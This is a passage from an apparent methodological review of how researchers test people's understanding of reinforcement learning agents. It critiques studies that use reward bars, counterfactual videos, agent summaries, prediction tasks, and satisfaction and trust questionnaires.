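Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars closely matched the questions, which asked which kind of reward mattered more to the agent. The bars had one colour for each kind, and one participant explained an answer by saying that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". In Ms. Pacman, the researchers had also used the Q-values to decide on the right answers, so the bars showed participants part of the evidence for those answers. The result shows that laypeople can read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that they could recognise the agent's priorities without them.

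Some questions were very hard. Each had three possible answers, so guessing would give 33%. Only 18% to 26% of the people who watched videos recognised that the Fast and Furious agent prioritised speeding up over changing lanes. With reward bars, 44% got this right when they saw typical moments and 55% when they saw important ones. For the Ms. Pacman agent that preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, no group scored above 31%.

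Even 33% may be too low a baseline. On the highway, "indifferent" was the right answer to only one of the 12 comparisons, assuming the researchers based the answers on the rewards. Someone who ignored that option and guessed between the other two would be right 46% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by training more agents that are indifferent, or by leaving the option out.

#### Seeing the road not taken

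Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used three of the same sets of highway rewards to test a method called COViz. It makes a video showing, side by side, what the agent did and what would have happened if it had taken its second-choice action and then carried on as usual for seven steps. Participants watched four situations for each agent and said which kind of reward the agent gave higher priority.

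In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each agent.

| What participants saw | Right answers, first study | Right answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination beat either explanation alone in both studies (p < .001). In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them, but the first study didn't have this problem and produced nearly the same result.

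Another difference between the groups may explain much of the gain. People who saw only reward bars got them for the action the agent chose, while people who saw the combination also got bars for the action it rejected. Another group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much the extra bars contributed.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the chance level is unclear. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward bars as better than random. This can't be right if each question had two possible answers, because guessing would then give 50%. It makes sense if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon and colleagues' study. But none of the three agents was indifferent between any two rewards, so participants who ignored that option would still get 50% by guessing. Only the combination of COViz and reward bars led to scores clearly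 above 50%.

The answer key may have a problem too. Amitai and colleagues call one agent tricky because its top priority, changing lanes, was closely connected to its second, being in the right-hand lane. But their list of rewards gives this agent 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and only 3 for changing lanes. Either they named the wrong agent or its behaviour didn't follow the order of its rewards.

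#### Comparing scores across studies

Huber and colleagues compare their counterfactual pictures with other explanations by the share of the maximum score that people achieved. They give 50% for their pictures and 60% for Septon and colleagues' reward bars. But random guessing would score about 20% on the test of the pictures, where participants pick one of five objects, and 33% on the test of reward bars, where each question has three answers. With the usual correction for chance, the scores become 0.38 and 0.40, so most of the apparent advantage of reward bars comes from a test that is easier to guess.

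### Testing knowledge of the reward function

A participant can know the order of an agent's priorities without knowing its reward function, which specifies how many points each action is worth. Suppose one participant thinks the Fast and Furious agent gets 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and another thinks it gets 8 points and 1 point. Both have the order right, but the first would expect the agent to prefer two lane changes to speeding up once (10 points against 8), and the second would expect the opposite (2 against 8).

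It makes more sense to show participants pairs of outcomes, such as two short drives, and ask which would earn the agent more than to ask them for the reward values. An agent behaves the same way if researchers double all its rewards and penalties, so asking for numbers would unfairly mark down someone who gives twice the true values but understands the trade-off perfectly. Researchers can calculate the right answer for each pair from the reward function, and include close cases to find out how precise a person's knowledge is.

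*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes a set of tests for people's understanding of rewards and an experiment to compare ways of explaining rewards. It focuses on robots that have to learn what a person wants. A person who knows where the reward a robot has learned is wrong can correct it more efficiently.

A more practical test is to have people choose a reward function for training an agent, as developers have to do. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who work with RL chose between reward functions with and without a score for how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of the agent's behaviour. The researchers recorded how often participants chose a function that led to a better policy. When the score is shown, though, a developer can succeed by trusting it without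 understanding the reward.

### Asking what would change the agent's mind

Counterfactual questions can separate beliefs that lead to the same prediction. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a power pill when a ghost is nearby. It may be avoiding the ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the shortest path. A researcher can ask participants what the agent would do if the ghost were not there, then remove the ghost and run the agent to get the correct answer.

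Gyevnar and Towers describe two forms of the test. Participants either choose from a list of changes, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager, or edit the situation themselves. Their task may be to change the agent's action in any way or to make it take one particular action.

Scoring is easy if any change that alters the agent's action counts as right, but a participant who deletes everything on the map will probably do that without showing much understanding. Researchers may therefore want the smallest change instead. In the game used in *RACCER*, an agent tries to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls are in the way. Two situations can look almost identical and still be many moves apart, so *RACCER* measures the size of a change by the number of actions needed to get from one situation to the other. Many other methods measure how much of the picture changes.

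A small change that works as intended can still give a false impression. Suppose an agent could open a door with either a red or a blue key but always picks up the blue one. The statement "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is true, but someone who hears it might expect the agent to look for red keys. Researchers who write the list of answers should check that each situation on it could occur when the agent follows its own policy.

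### Choosing the better agent

Many people who will never need to describe an agent may still have to choose one. In a typical test, participants see two agents and say which one they would want to play for them. The researchers know which agent scores higher on average, so the answers are easy to mark.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this test to compare ways of summarising an agent's behaviour. Their program picks out moments when the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own Q-values:

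$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$

The importance of a state, *I*(*s*), is the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst available actions. At the tank game's first decision point, where the Q-values ranged from −313 to 31, it would be 344. In a corridor where every action leads to much the same future, it would be close to zero. A poorly trained agent may have inaccurate Q-values, so the program may miss moments that a good player would consider important.

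The researchers trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave them average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people compared the agents two at a time. For each agent they saw five clips, chosen by the program, chosen at random, or taken from the start of play.

People picked the better agent most often with the program's clips. Their odds of being right were 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if they were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right 78% of the time with the program's clips. Opening clips were much worse, and especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the weakest. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some people concluded that it would soon die.

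#### Why choosing needs less understanding

People's reasons show that they needed to know little to prefer an agent. One participant preferred an agent because it had "more of the screen cleared", and another wrote, "He went the way I would have."

In the second experiment, 48 people tried a version of the program that avoids showing similar clips. This version helped most with the hardest choice, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often mentioned that a ghost had caught the weaker agent in one of the clips. This was a good reason to choose the other agent, but someone could notice the ghost catching the agent without knowing what either agent was trying to do or how it decided where to go.

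*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which the same 134 participants took both kinds of test. They watched clips of three Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards, some with saliency maps overlaid. For each agent, they selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They gained a point for each right object and usually lost one for each wrong object. They also chose between pairs of agents three times.

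| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Better agent chosen, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Guessing would give 1.5 right choices out of 3. People who saw random clips with saliency maps had by far the lowest object score, but they were nearly as good at choosing an agent as people who saw the important clips. They also chose better than people who saw random clips alone, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .062). Still, their poor knowledge of what mattered to the agents did not noticeably hurt their choices.

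Participants also described each agent's strategy in writing. This was harder than selecting objects because they had to say how the agent used the objects. With important clips, saliency maps made no difference to the object score but may have improved the description score, from 1.50 to 2.13 points (p = .088). The gain came mainly from people noticing that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pacman, which they could not report by selecting objects from a list.

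#### When choosing needs something else

Choosing between agents can also require knowledge that describing an agent doesn't. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, the altered pictures helped people identify what mattered to the agents but did not help them choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know the game well enough. An aggressive agent can make up for an early death by eating blue ghosts, but people tend to assume that an agent that lives longer will score more.

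Researchers can also ask people to choose between agents that are equally good at different things. After *RACCER*'s prediction test, 121 people chose between an agent that went around walls to save costs and one that chopped through them to save time. Participants had correctly predicted 76% of the agents' actions with one kind of counterfactual explanation and 71% with the other. But when asked which agent would be cheaper and which would be faster, they were right only 53% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may have forgotten which agent was which, since they had studied one after the other, or they may have learned the actions common to both agents without noticing the difference between them.

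A study can reduce these problems by explaining what counts as a good score and letting people look at both agents again while they choose. It should also ask for reasons, because a right answer to a two-option question is weak evidence of understanding.

### Finding faults

An easy way to test whether people can find a fault in an agent is to introduce one deliberately. Huber and colleagues describe a study by Olson and colleagues in which people compared two agents playing Space Invaders, a game in which the player fires a laser cannon at approaching aliens. One of the agents could not see the cannon. People could tell the agents apart when they were shown counterfactual images.

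This didn't require much understanding of either agent's strategy. In the pictures for the faulty agent, the other objects changed frequently but the cannon never did, so people only had to look for what stayed the same. Few real faults would be this easy to spot. For example, an agent may detect everything on the screen and still respond badly to one rare combination of objects.

Participants in such a test also know that something is wrong. A developer checking an ordinary agent doesn't know whether it has a fault, and may waste time on behaviour that is odd but harmless. A more realistic test would include some agents without faults and count false alarms as well as the faults people find, so that someone who calls every agent faulty doesn't get a perfect score.

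Researchers can make the test more sensitive by creating several versions of an agent that have the same fault at increasing severity, then asking people to rank them. Each pair in the right order earns a point, and guessing earns half the points on average. Researchers could use Amir and Amir's agents for this, since they differed only in how long they had trained. But a correct ranking shows only that people noticed which agents played worse. To find out whether people know what is wrong, researchers have to ask for the cause, as in the study of the recipe-making agent.

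### Predicting success and failure

Someone deciding when to rely on an agent needs to know where it will fail. Researchers can test this knowledge by showing people a new situation or task and asking whether the agent will succeed. This works even when nobody could list the agent's possible actions. For example, an agent built on a language model may act by writing code, and a person who couldn't predict the code might still have a good idea of whether it will work.

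Predictions of whether an agent will succeed are easy to check if success is clearly defined. But if an agent completes 90% of its tasks, a participant who always predicts success scores 90%, so researchers may prefer to use equal numbers of successes and failures. Participants then need to know that the numbers are equal, or those with an accurate view of the agent will predict too many successes.

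Asking for a probability gives more information. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. On the original set of tasks, a participant who always says 90% scores 0.09. One who says 95% for the tasks the agent completes and 40% for those it fails scores about 0.02.

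As with next-action prediction, a group that has never seen the agent would provide a baseline, since people can predict many failures just by recognising which tasks are hard. The best questions are about tasks that are easy for people and hard for the agent, or the reverse.

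## Explanation-satisfaction and trust scales

Rating scales take far less preparation than tests of goals, predictions or counterfactuals. Participants read a short list of statements and mark how much they agree with each. *Measures for explainable AI* contains two such scales. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has seven statements about an explanation, and the XAI Trust Scale (XAI means explainable AI) has eight about the tool.

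### What the statements are about

Participants answer on a five-point scale from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly". Researchers turn the answers into numbers from 1 to 5, then add them up or average them. They reverse the score for one statement on the trust scale, "I am wary of the [tool]", because agreeing with it shows less trust. Both lists mix several topics:

| Topic | Satisfaction scale | Trust scale |
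|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | I know how the tool works; the explanation has enough detail; it seems complete; it shows me how accurate the tool is | The tool's outputs are very predictable |
| Liking | The explanation is satisfying | I like using the tool to make decisions |
| Usefulness | The explanation tells me how to use the tool; it helps with my goals | The tool works quickly; it does better than a human novice |
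| Reliability | None | I am confident in the tool; it is always correct; I feel safe relying on it; I am wary of it |

*Measures for explainable AI* defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand a system well enough, and warns that people can feel satisfied with a flawed understanding. The satisfaction scale is therefore designed to measure felt understanding, but its total also includes other judgments, such as usefulness. Someone who found an explanation clear but useless could get the same total as someone who found it useful but confusing.

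A good mental model can lower a person's score on the trust scale. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and anyone who knows when an agent fails should disagree with that. Anyone who knows that an agent's policy is stochastic also has reason to doubt that its outputs are very predictable.

Some statements also fit RL agents badly. For example, a Ms. Pacman agent gives no advice, so nobody uses it to make decisions. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that researchers would have to reword the trust scale for robots, and that existing scales often include items that don't apply to a new setting. However, a reworded statement may no longer measure the same thing.

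### How researchers chose the satisfaction items

To develop the satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) took seven qualities of explanations from the psychological literature, such as completeness and usefulness, and wrote nine statements about them. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers funded by DARPA, a US military research agency, 35 people marked each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction.

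Hoffman and colleagues converted these answers into a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half the raters found an item essential or useful. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists, which corresponds to 80% approval, but 0.43 among people with PhDs. They considered the agreement reasonably high, although two of the four group averages they report fall below 0.50, which they cite as the usual minimum.

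They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement a satisfied person would disagree with, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness or boredom now looks perfectly satisfied.

The 2023 version of the scale also leaves out a statement about knowing when to trust the tool. Some studies, including *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), still use the older eight-item version, so totals from different studies may not be comparable.

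Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was large but not quite statistically significant (p < .08). The scale's eight five-point items allow at most 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a longer version or a different scoring system.

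The volunteers may have disliked the mistakes in the bad explanation of cruise control, its many technical terms, or both. Several of those terms later appeared in the expert's explanation in *Measures for explainable AI*.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Researchers usually defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to its items move together:

$\alpha=\dfrac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\dfrac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$

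Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item *i*, and σ_T² is the variance of people's total scores. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An alpha of at least 0.70 is a common standard.

Suppose four people rate three statements:

| Participant | I know how it works | Satisfying | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
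| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 17.25 |

The item variances add up to 6.25 and the variance of the totals is 17.25, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6.25/17.25), or 0.96. If the answers to the three statements were unrelated, high and low ratings would tend to cancel out. The variance of the totals would then be only 6.25, and alpha would be 0.

Suppose these people were rating an explanation of the tank-game agent. Participants 1 and 2 are wrongly sure that the agent protects its friends. Participants 3 and 4 have worked out that it ignores enemy tanks, but feel there is a lot they still don't know. Alpha is still 0.96, because the formula doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, which could be understanding, a good mood or a habit of agreeing.

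Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items have an average correlation of *r* with one another and similar variances, then:

$\alpha=\dfrac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$

If the items on a scale have an average correlation of 0.43 with each other, alpha is 0.69 with three items, 0.86 with eight and 0.96 with 30. Researchers can therefore raise alpha by asking the same thing in several ways.

For the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These numbers are inconsistent, since an average correlation of 0.71 among eight items would give an alpha of about 0.95. The alpha also appears right after the ratings from the DARPA meeting, before any description of the scale being used on an explanation, so it seems to measure how consistently the raters judged the items' relevance. That is little evidence of how users would answer.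 *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a lower but acceptable alpha of 0.746 from participants who used the scale to rate explanations.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) shows that a scale can have a good alpha without measuring something distinct. In this study of AI that identifies fake reviews, 166 people rated explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction, understandability and trust. The items for each quality had acceptable alphas, from 0.71 to 0.88. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so the ratings barely distinguished how well people thought they understood an explanation from how satisfied they were with it. The researchers kept the two separate because each was reliable and earlier work treats them as different concepts, though neither reason shows that participants could tell them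 apart.

### Validating the trust scales

The most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive." Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−.95 to −.96) and concluded that a single score could cover both.

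*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this questionnaire and the XAI Trust Scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems performed well while the other performed badly. When the car performed badly, it appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. When the chatbot performed badly, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

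The researchers used factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers vary as they would if a certain number of underlying attitudes were behind them. They judged the results by three standard measures of fit:

| Scale | Attitudes assumed | RMSEA (should be below .06) | SRMR (should be .08 or less) | CFI (should be .95 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 12 items | One | .157 | .085 | .887 |
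| Jian and colleagues, 10 items | Two: trust and distrust | .110 | .053 | .961 |
| XAI Trust Scale, 8 items | One | .073 | .021 | .986 |

The older questionnaire fitted poorly as a measure of a single attitude. It fitted better when trust and distrust were treated as separate attitudes and two weak items were removed, but it still missed one of the three standards. A later version of the analysis kept all 12 items and also supported two attitudes. The XAI Trust Scale came close to meeting all three standards. In a smaller 2023 study with an AI that estimated real estate prices, three of the same researchers had needed to remove items from that scale before it fitted well.

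Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split into two factors could also partly reflect wording, because all the distrust items on the older questionnaire are negative statements, which people sometimes misread. They argue that earlier theories of trust between people still support measuring distrust separately.

Alpha was high for both questionnaires, at .95 for the XAI Trust Scale and .96 and .86 for the trust and distrust items on the older one. But the researchers combined the ratings of good and bad systems. Nearly any favourable statement will get higher ratings for a chatbot that answers correctly than for one that gives wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown, and this alone makes the items correlate. Alpha could be lower in a typical study, where everyone rates the same agent.

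Both scales distinguished good AI from bad. On the older questionnaire, for example, average trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. This is evidence that the ratings respond to how a system performs, but the failures were so obvious that people could notice them without a mental model of the chatbot.

### The best case for questionnaires

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) introduces a 30-item questionnaire that comes closer to measuring understanding. It covers transparency (whether people can see why the agent gave its answer), usability (whether the explanations help) and simulatability (whether people could reproduce the agent's reasoning). For example, participants rate whether they could repeat the agent's steps or apply its reasoning to new problems. Many items are worded negatively, so agreeing with everything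 doesn't produce a high score.

The researchers tested the new questionnaire on 286 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, such as a decision tree or similar past cases, and an eighth saw none. After five practice questions and 14 main ones, everyone rated the agent's trustworthiness and social competence on existing questionnaires, then completed the new one.

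People who gave the agent higher explainability scores also trusted it more (ρ = .56, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order) and found it more socially competent (ρ = .43). They also answered slightly more of the questions correctly (ρ = .15, p = .01). Silva and colleagues point out that the new questionnaire and the trust questionnaire share no items, so the correlation between them isn't simply the result of asking the same questions twice.

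Scores also differed between some kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations averaged 177 points out of 210, compared with 158 for no explanation (p = .012). A table of probabilities for each answer averaged 145, significantly less than any other kind of explanation. The researchers adjusted for a baseline rating taken after the practice questions, which makes it less likely that the groups just differed in how generously they rated.

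The researchers also used the answers to produce a 14-item version. Its three parts had alphas of .83, .82 and .81, which changed little when recalculated on random thirds of the sample. The short version still needs testing on new people.

This is better evidence than most rating scales have. It suggests that people's ratings contain some information about how well they are doing and can show when an explanation is hard to use. But the link with accuracy is weak. As a rough guide, squaring the correlations suggests that explainability scores accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust but only 2% of the variation in accuracy. The kind of explanation people saw made no significant difference to their accuracy or trust.

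The scores are even harder to treat as a measure of people's mental models, because the agent had no reasoning for people to understand. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including those supporting wrong answers, and told participants that a different agent was answering each question. Participants who strongly agreed that they understood the agent's decision-making process were rating how plausible the explanations sounded.

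The group that received no explanations still averaged 158 points, or 5.3 out of 7 per item, on a questionnaire largely about explanations. These participants may have counted the agent's suggestions as explanations, or rated their general impression of the agent.

### Why trust is a poor stand-in for understanding

Silva and colleagues' agent was right on nine of the 14 main questions, and they suggest that this helped people who trusted it get good scores. If it had been wrong on nine, the same trust could have lowered their scores.

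Someone who understands an agent should trust it about as much as it deserves, which researchers call calibrated trust. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and another completes 30%, and newcomers expect both to complete 60%. A perfect explanation would raise their estimate for the first agent by 30 percentage points and lower it by 30 for the second, leaving average trust unchanged. A researcher who tested only the first agent would see trust rise, but couldn't tell from that alone whether people understood the agent better or had just been persuaded to trust it more.

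A good explanation can also lower trust in an agent that has just done the right thing. Wachowiak and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a correct decision for the wrong reasons. The eight people who noticed that the tank agent overestimated the danger of future maps had good reason to trust it less than those who saw only that it played well.

A single trust score also doesn't show why trust is low. Scharowski and colleagues point out that one person may have seen a system fail, while another may know too little to judge it. These two people have very different mental models but could get the same score. Separate ratings of trust and distrust would help distinguish them, since the first person should report high distrust and the second should report little trust or distrust.

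Someone can have high trust and high distrust in the same system at once. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who relies on a chatbot for poems but always checks its scientific references. This person knows more about the chatbot than someone who trusts it for everything, but would get a lower overall trust score.

To use trust as evidence of understanding, researchers would need to test agents of known and different quality and check that an explanation moved trust in the right direction for each. They would also need to ask how much people trust the agent on particular tasks, since an agent may be good at some and bad at others.

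### Testing the link in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* reports an experiment that measured prediction, satisfaction and trust in the same people. The researchers expected causal explanations to help people understand an RL agent's strategy, and better understanding to increase their trust in the agent.

The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions. The researchers specified which things in the game affected which others, and a program learned the size of these effects while the agent trained. The program could then generate answers to questions about why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. For example, if someone asked why the agent had not built barracks, the answer might be that building a supply depot was better because more depots would help the agent destroy enemy units and buildings.

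The 120 participants were divided evenly among four groups. One group saw these causal explanations, another saw more detailed ones, a third saw simpler explanations that named something the action was likely to increase, and the last saw only the game. After some training, everyone watched five 15-second clips and completed the satisfaction ratings after each. The groups with explanations could ask as many questions as they liked about each clip.

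Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one, for a maximum of 16. Finally, they completed the trust ratings.

| What participants saw | Average score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 63% |
| Simpler explanations | 8.97 | 56% |
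| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

Causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than the simpler ones (p = .034) or no explanation (p = .006). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Four of the clips showed behaviour like that in the earlier clips, and four required people to combine what they had learned. People did slightly worse on the four that required combining.

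Answering "I don't know" earned points, so a participant who chose it every time would score 8, almost as high as the average for the group given no explanation. But participants rarely chose that answer, and giving it no points barely changed the averages.

The satisfaction results were less clear. This table shows how much higher the causal group's average ratings were on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Compared with simpler explanations | Compared with no explanation |
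|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 (p = .012) | 0.71 (p = .061) |
| Enough detail | 1.01 (p = .002) | 0.75 (p = .039) |
| Satisfying | 0.74 (p = .029) | 0.63 (p = .082) |
| I understand | 0.40 (p = .316) | 0.33 (p = .497) |

Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, detailed and satisfying than the simpler ones. But the ratings differed least on how well people felt they understood, which is the rating closest to what the prediction test was meant to measure. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of this size. Even so, a researcher who collected only the "I understand" ratings would have had little reason to think the causal explanations worked.

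The group with no explanation rated its experience slightly higher on all four items than the group with simpler explanations did. This is another sign that people answer such questions even when they have seen no explanation to rate.

Participants rated whether they were confident in the agent and whether it was predictable, reliable and safe. The causal group's average ratings were fairly high, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This is especially surprising for predictability, because people who had seen causal explanations were measurably better at predicting the agent but didn't rate it as significantly more predictable.

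The researchers suggest that people may need more time with an agent before they trust it, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it played poorly, the lack of extra trust could mean that the explanations worked. The experiment can't settle this because it used only one agent, and the researchers don't report how well it played. They also compared group averages, which can't show whether the people who understood the agent best trusted it more or less than others did.

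### What the scales are good for

Satisfaction matters when people can choose whether to use a system. Hoffman and colleagues argue that perhaps the most powerful and direct test of an explainable system is how easily prospective users adopt it. Their example is early medical AI, whose developers found that doctors would not take its diagnoses on faith. They also accept that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. Finding that users are satisfied is still useful to a company that wants to know whether customers will use its product, even if those customers learn little about how it works.

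The scales also help designers learn which explanations people prefer. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommends measuring users' satisfaction with explanations during the design cycle, when the explanations are still easy to change. It cites a study by Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. A designer could learn this from a few short questionnaires, which don't require an answer key.

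Low ratings are more informative than high ones. People can easily think they understand an agent when they don't, but if most report that an explanation is missing something or that they don't know how to use it, the designer probably has a problem to fix. The ratings are most helpful when researchers look at each item separately, because in a total, a high score for usefulness can offset a low score for detail.

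Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust several times during a study, for example after individual decisions or explanations, instead of once at the end. A person may start out cautious, gain confidence from a good explanation and lose it after a mistake that no human would make. If trust drops sharply after one of an agent's moves, researchers know which move to ask people about.

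## How far self-reported understanding departs from accuracy

Rating scales could replace tests if people who felt they understood an agent really did. Researchers have checked this by making three different comparisons, which studies often mix up:

- between answers: is a person right more often on the answers they feel sure of?
- between people: do those who feel they understand the agent score higher than those who don't?
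- between explanations: does the one with the best ratings also produce the highest accuracy?

Self-rated understanding can relate to accuracy differently across explanations, across people, and within one person. Suppose people who see a polished video rate their understanding at 4 out of 5 on average and answer 40% of the test questions correctly, while people who see a dull chart average 3 out of 5 and answer 60% correctly. The video gets higher ratings but leads to lower test scores. Yet within each group, people with higher ratings may still score higher, and each person may be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A single correlation across all participants would not separate these relationships.

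### Confidence and overconfidence

Overconfidence is the difference between how often people expect to be right and how often they are:

$\text{overconfidence}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}$

Someone who is 80% sure on average and gets 50% of the answers right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Their confidence may still be informative. If they were 90% sure of each right answer and 70% sure of each wrong one, a researcher could use their confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

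This formula needs confidence as a probability, but most studies of agents collect it on a five-point scale, and no agreed method converts one into the other. On a question with four options, "neutral" might mean 50% (halfway between impossible and certain), 62.5% (halfway between a guess and certainty) or 25% ("I have no idea"). Researchers who want to measure overconfidence should ask for a percentage and remind participants that a pure guess has a 25% chance of being correct.

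### Confidence in the Ms. Pacman study

Towers and colleagues collected enough data for all three comparisons. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Their 100 participants saw a moment from an agent's game with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had.

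Everyone answered four questions with each of four explanations:

- a training video, which showed what the agent had done in a similar situation during training;
- a reward forecast for its next 40 steps, in words and a chart;
- a sentence naming its next action;
- a saliency map.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. After each set of four questions, they rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

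| Explanation | Right answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Rated ease, out of 5 | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 8 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three of their four questions right. Only the training video led to results much better than chance.

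Only the agent trained to lose a life received negative rewards, so a minus sign in the reward forecast was enough to identify its goal. People got this goal right 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time. Many people missed the clue. Someone who always used the minus sign, and otherwise guessed among the other three goals, would have averaged 50% overall.

The other two explanations produced some systematic mistakes. With the next-action sentence, people recognised the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have recognised it 36% of the time even if their choices had been unrelated to the agent's real goal. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the neural network differed in which objects they associated with which goal.

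#### Were people right when they felt sure?

This table combines the two highest and the two lowest confidence ratings, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Explanation | Right when unconfident | Right when neutral | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Reward forecast | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next-action sentence | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
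| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

Confidence predicted accuracy weakly for the training video and hardly at all for the other three explanations. The published counts imply a correlation between confidence and being right of about .11 for the video and between −.07 and .05 for the others.

When people saw the next-action sentence, their accuracy stayed between 28% and 30% across the three middle confidence ratings. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell with each increase in confidence, but the counts don't quite support this. The apparent decline depends on 9 "very unconfident" answers, of which 5 were right, and 48 "very confident" ones, of which 10 were right.

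The counts also pool everyone's answers, so a difference between confident and unconfident answers could partly reflect differences between more and less confident people. It would be better to compare each participant's confident answers with their own unconfident ones.

Towers and colleagues conclude that people were often highly overconfident, but the amount depends on how confidence ratings are converted to percentages. For the training video, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5. If the scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, people were overconfident by about 15 percentage points. The figure is 23 points if the scale runs from 25% to 100%, and 6 points if "very confident" means only 75% sure.

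The conclusion is better supported for the saliency maps. People marked 188 of those 400 answers "confident" or "very confident", but only 24% of the 188 were right, about what they would have achieved by guessing among four options. That accuracy is too low to fit any sensible reading of "confident".

#### Did people who felt sure score higher?

Towers and colleagues report that a person's average confidence was only very weakly related to their overall accuracy, but they give no coefficient. The total time people spent on the questions predicted accuracy better (r = .325). With the next-action sentence, right answers also took longer than wrong ones, perhaps because people were working out how the action could serve each goal.

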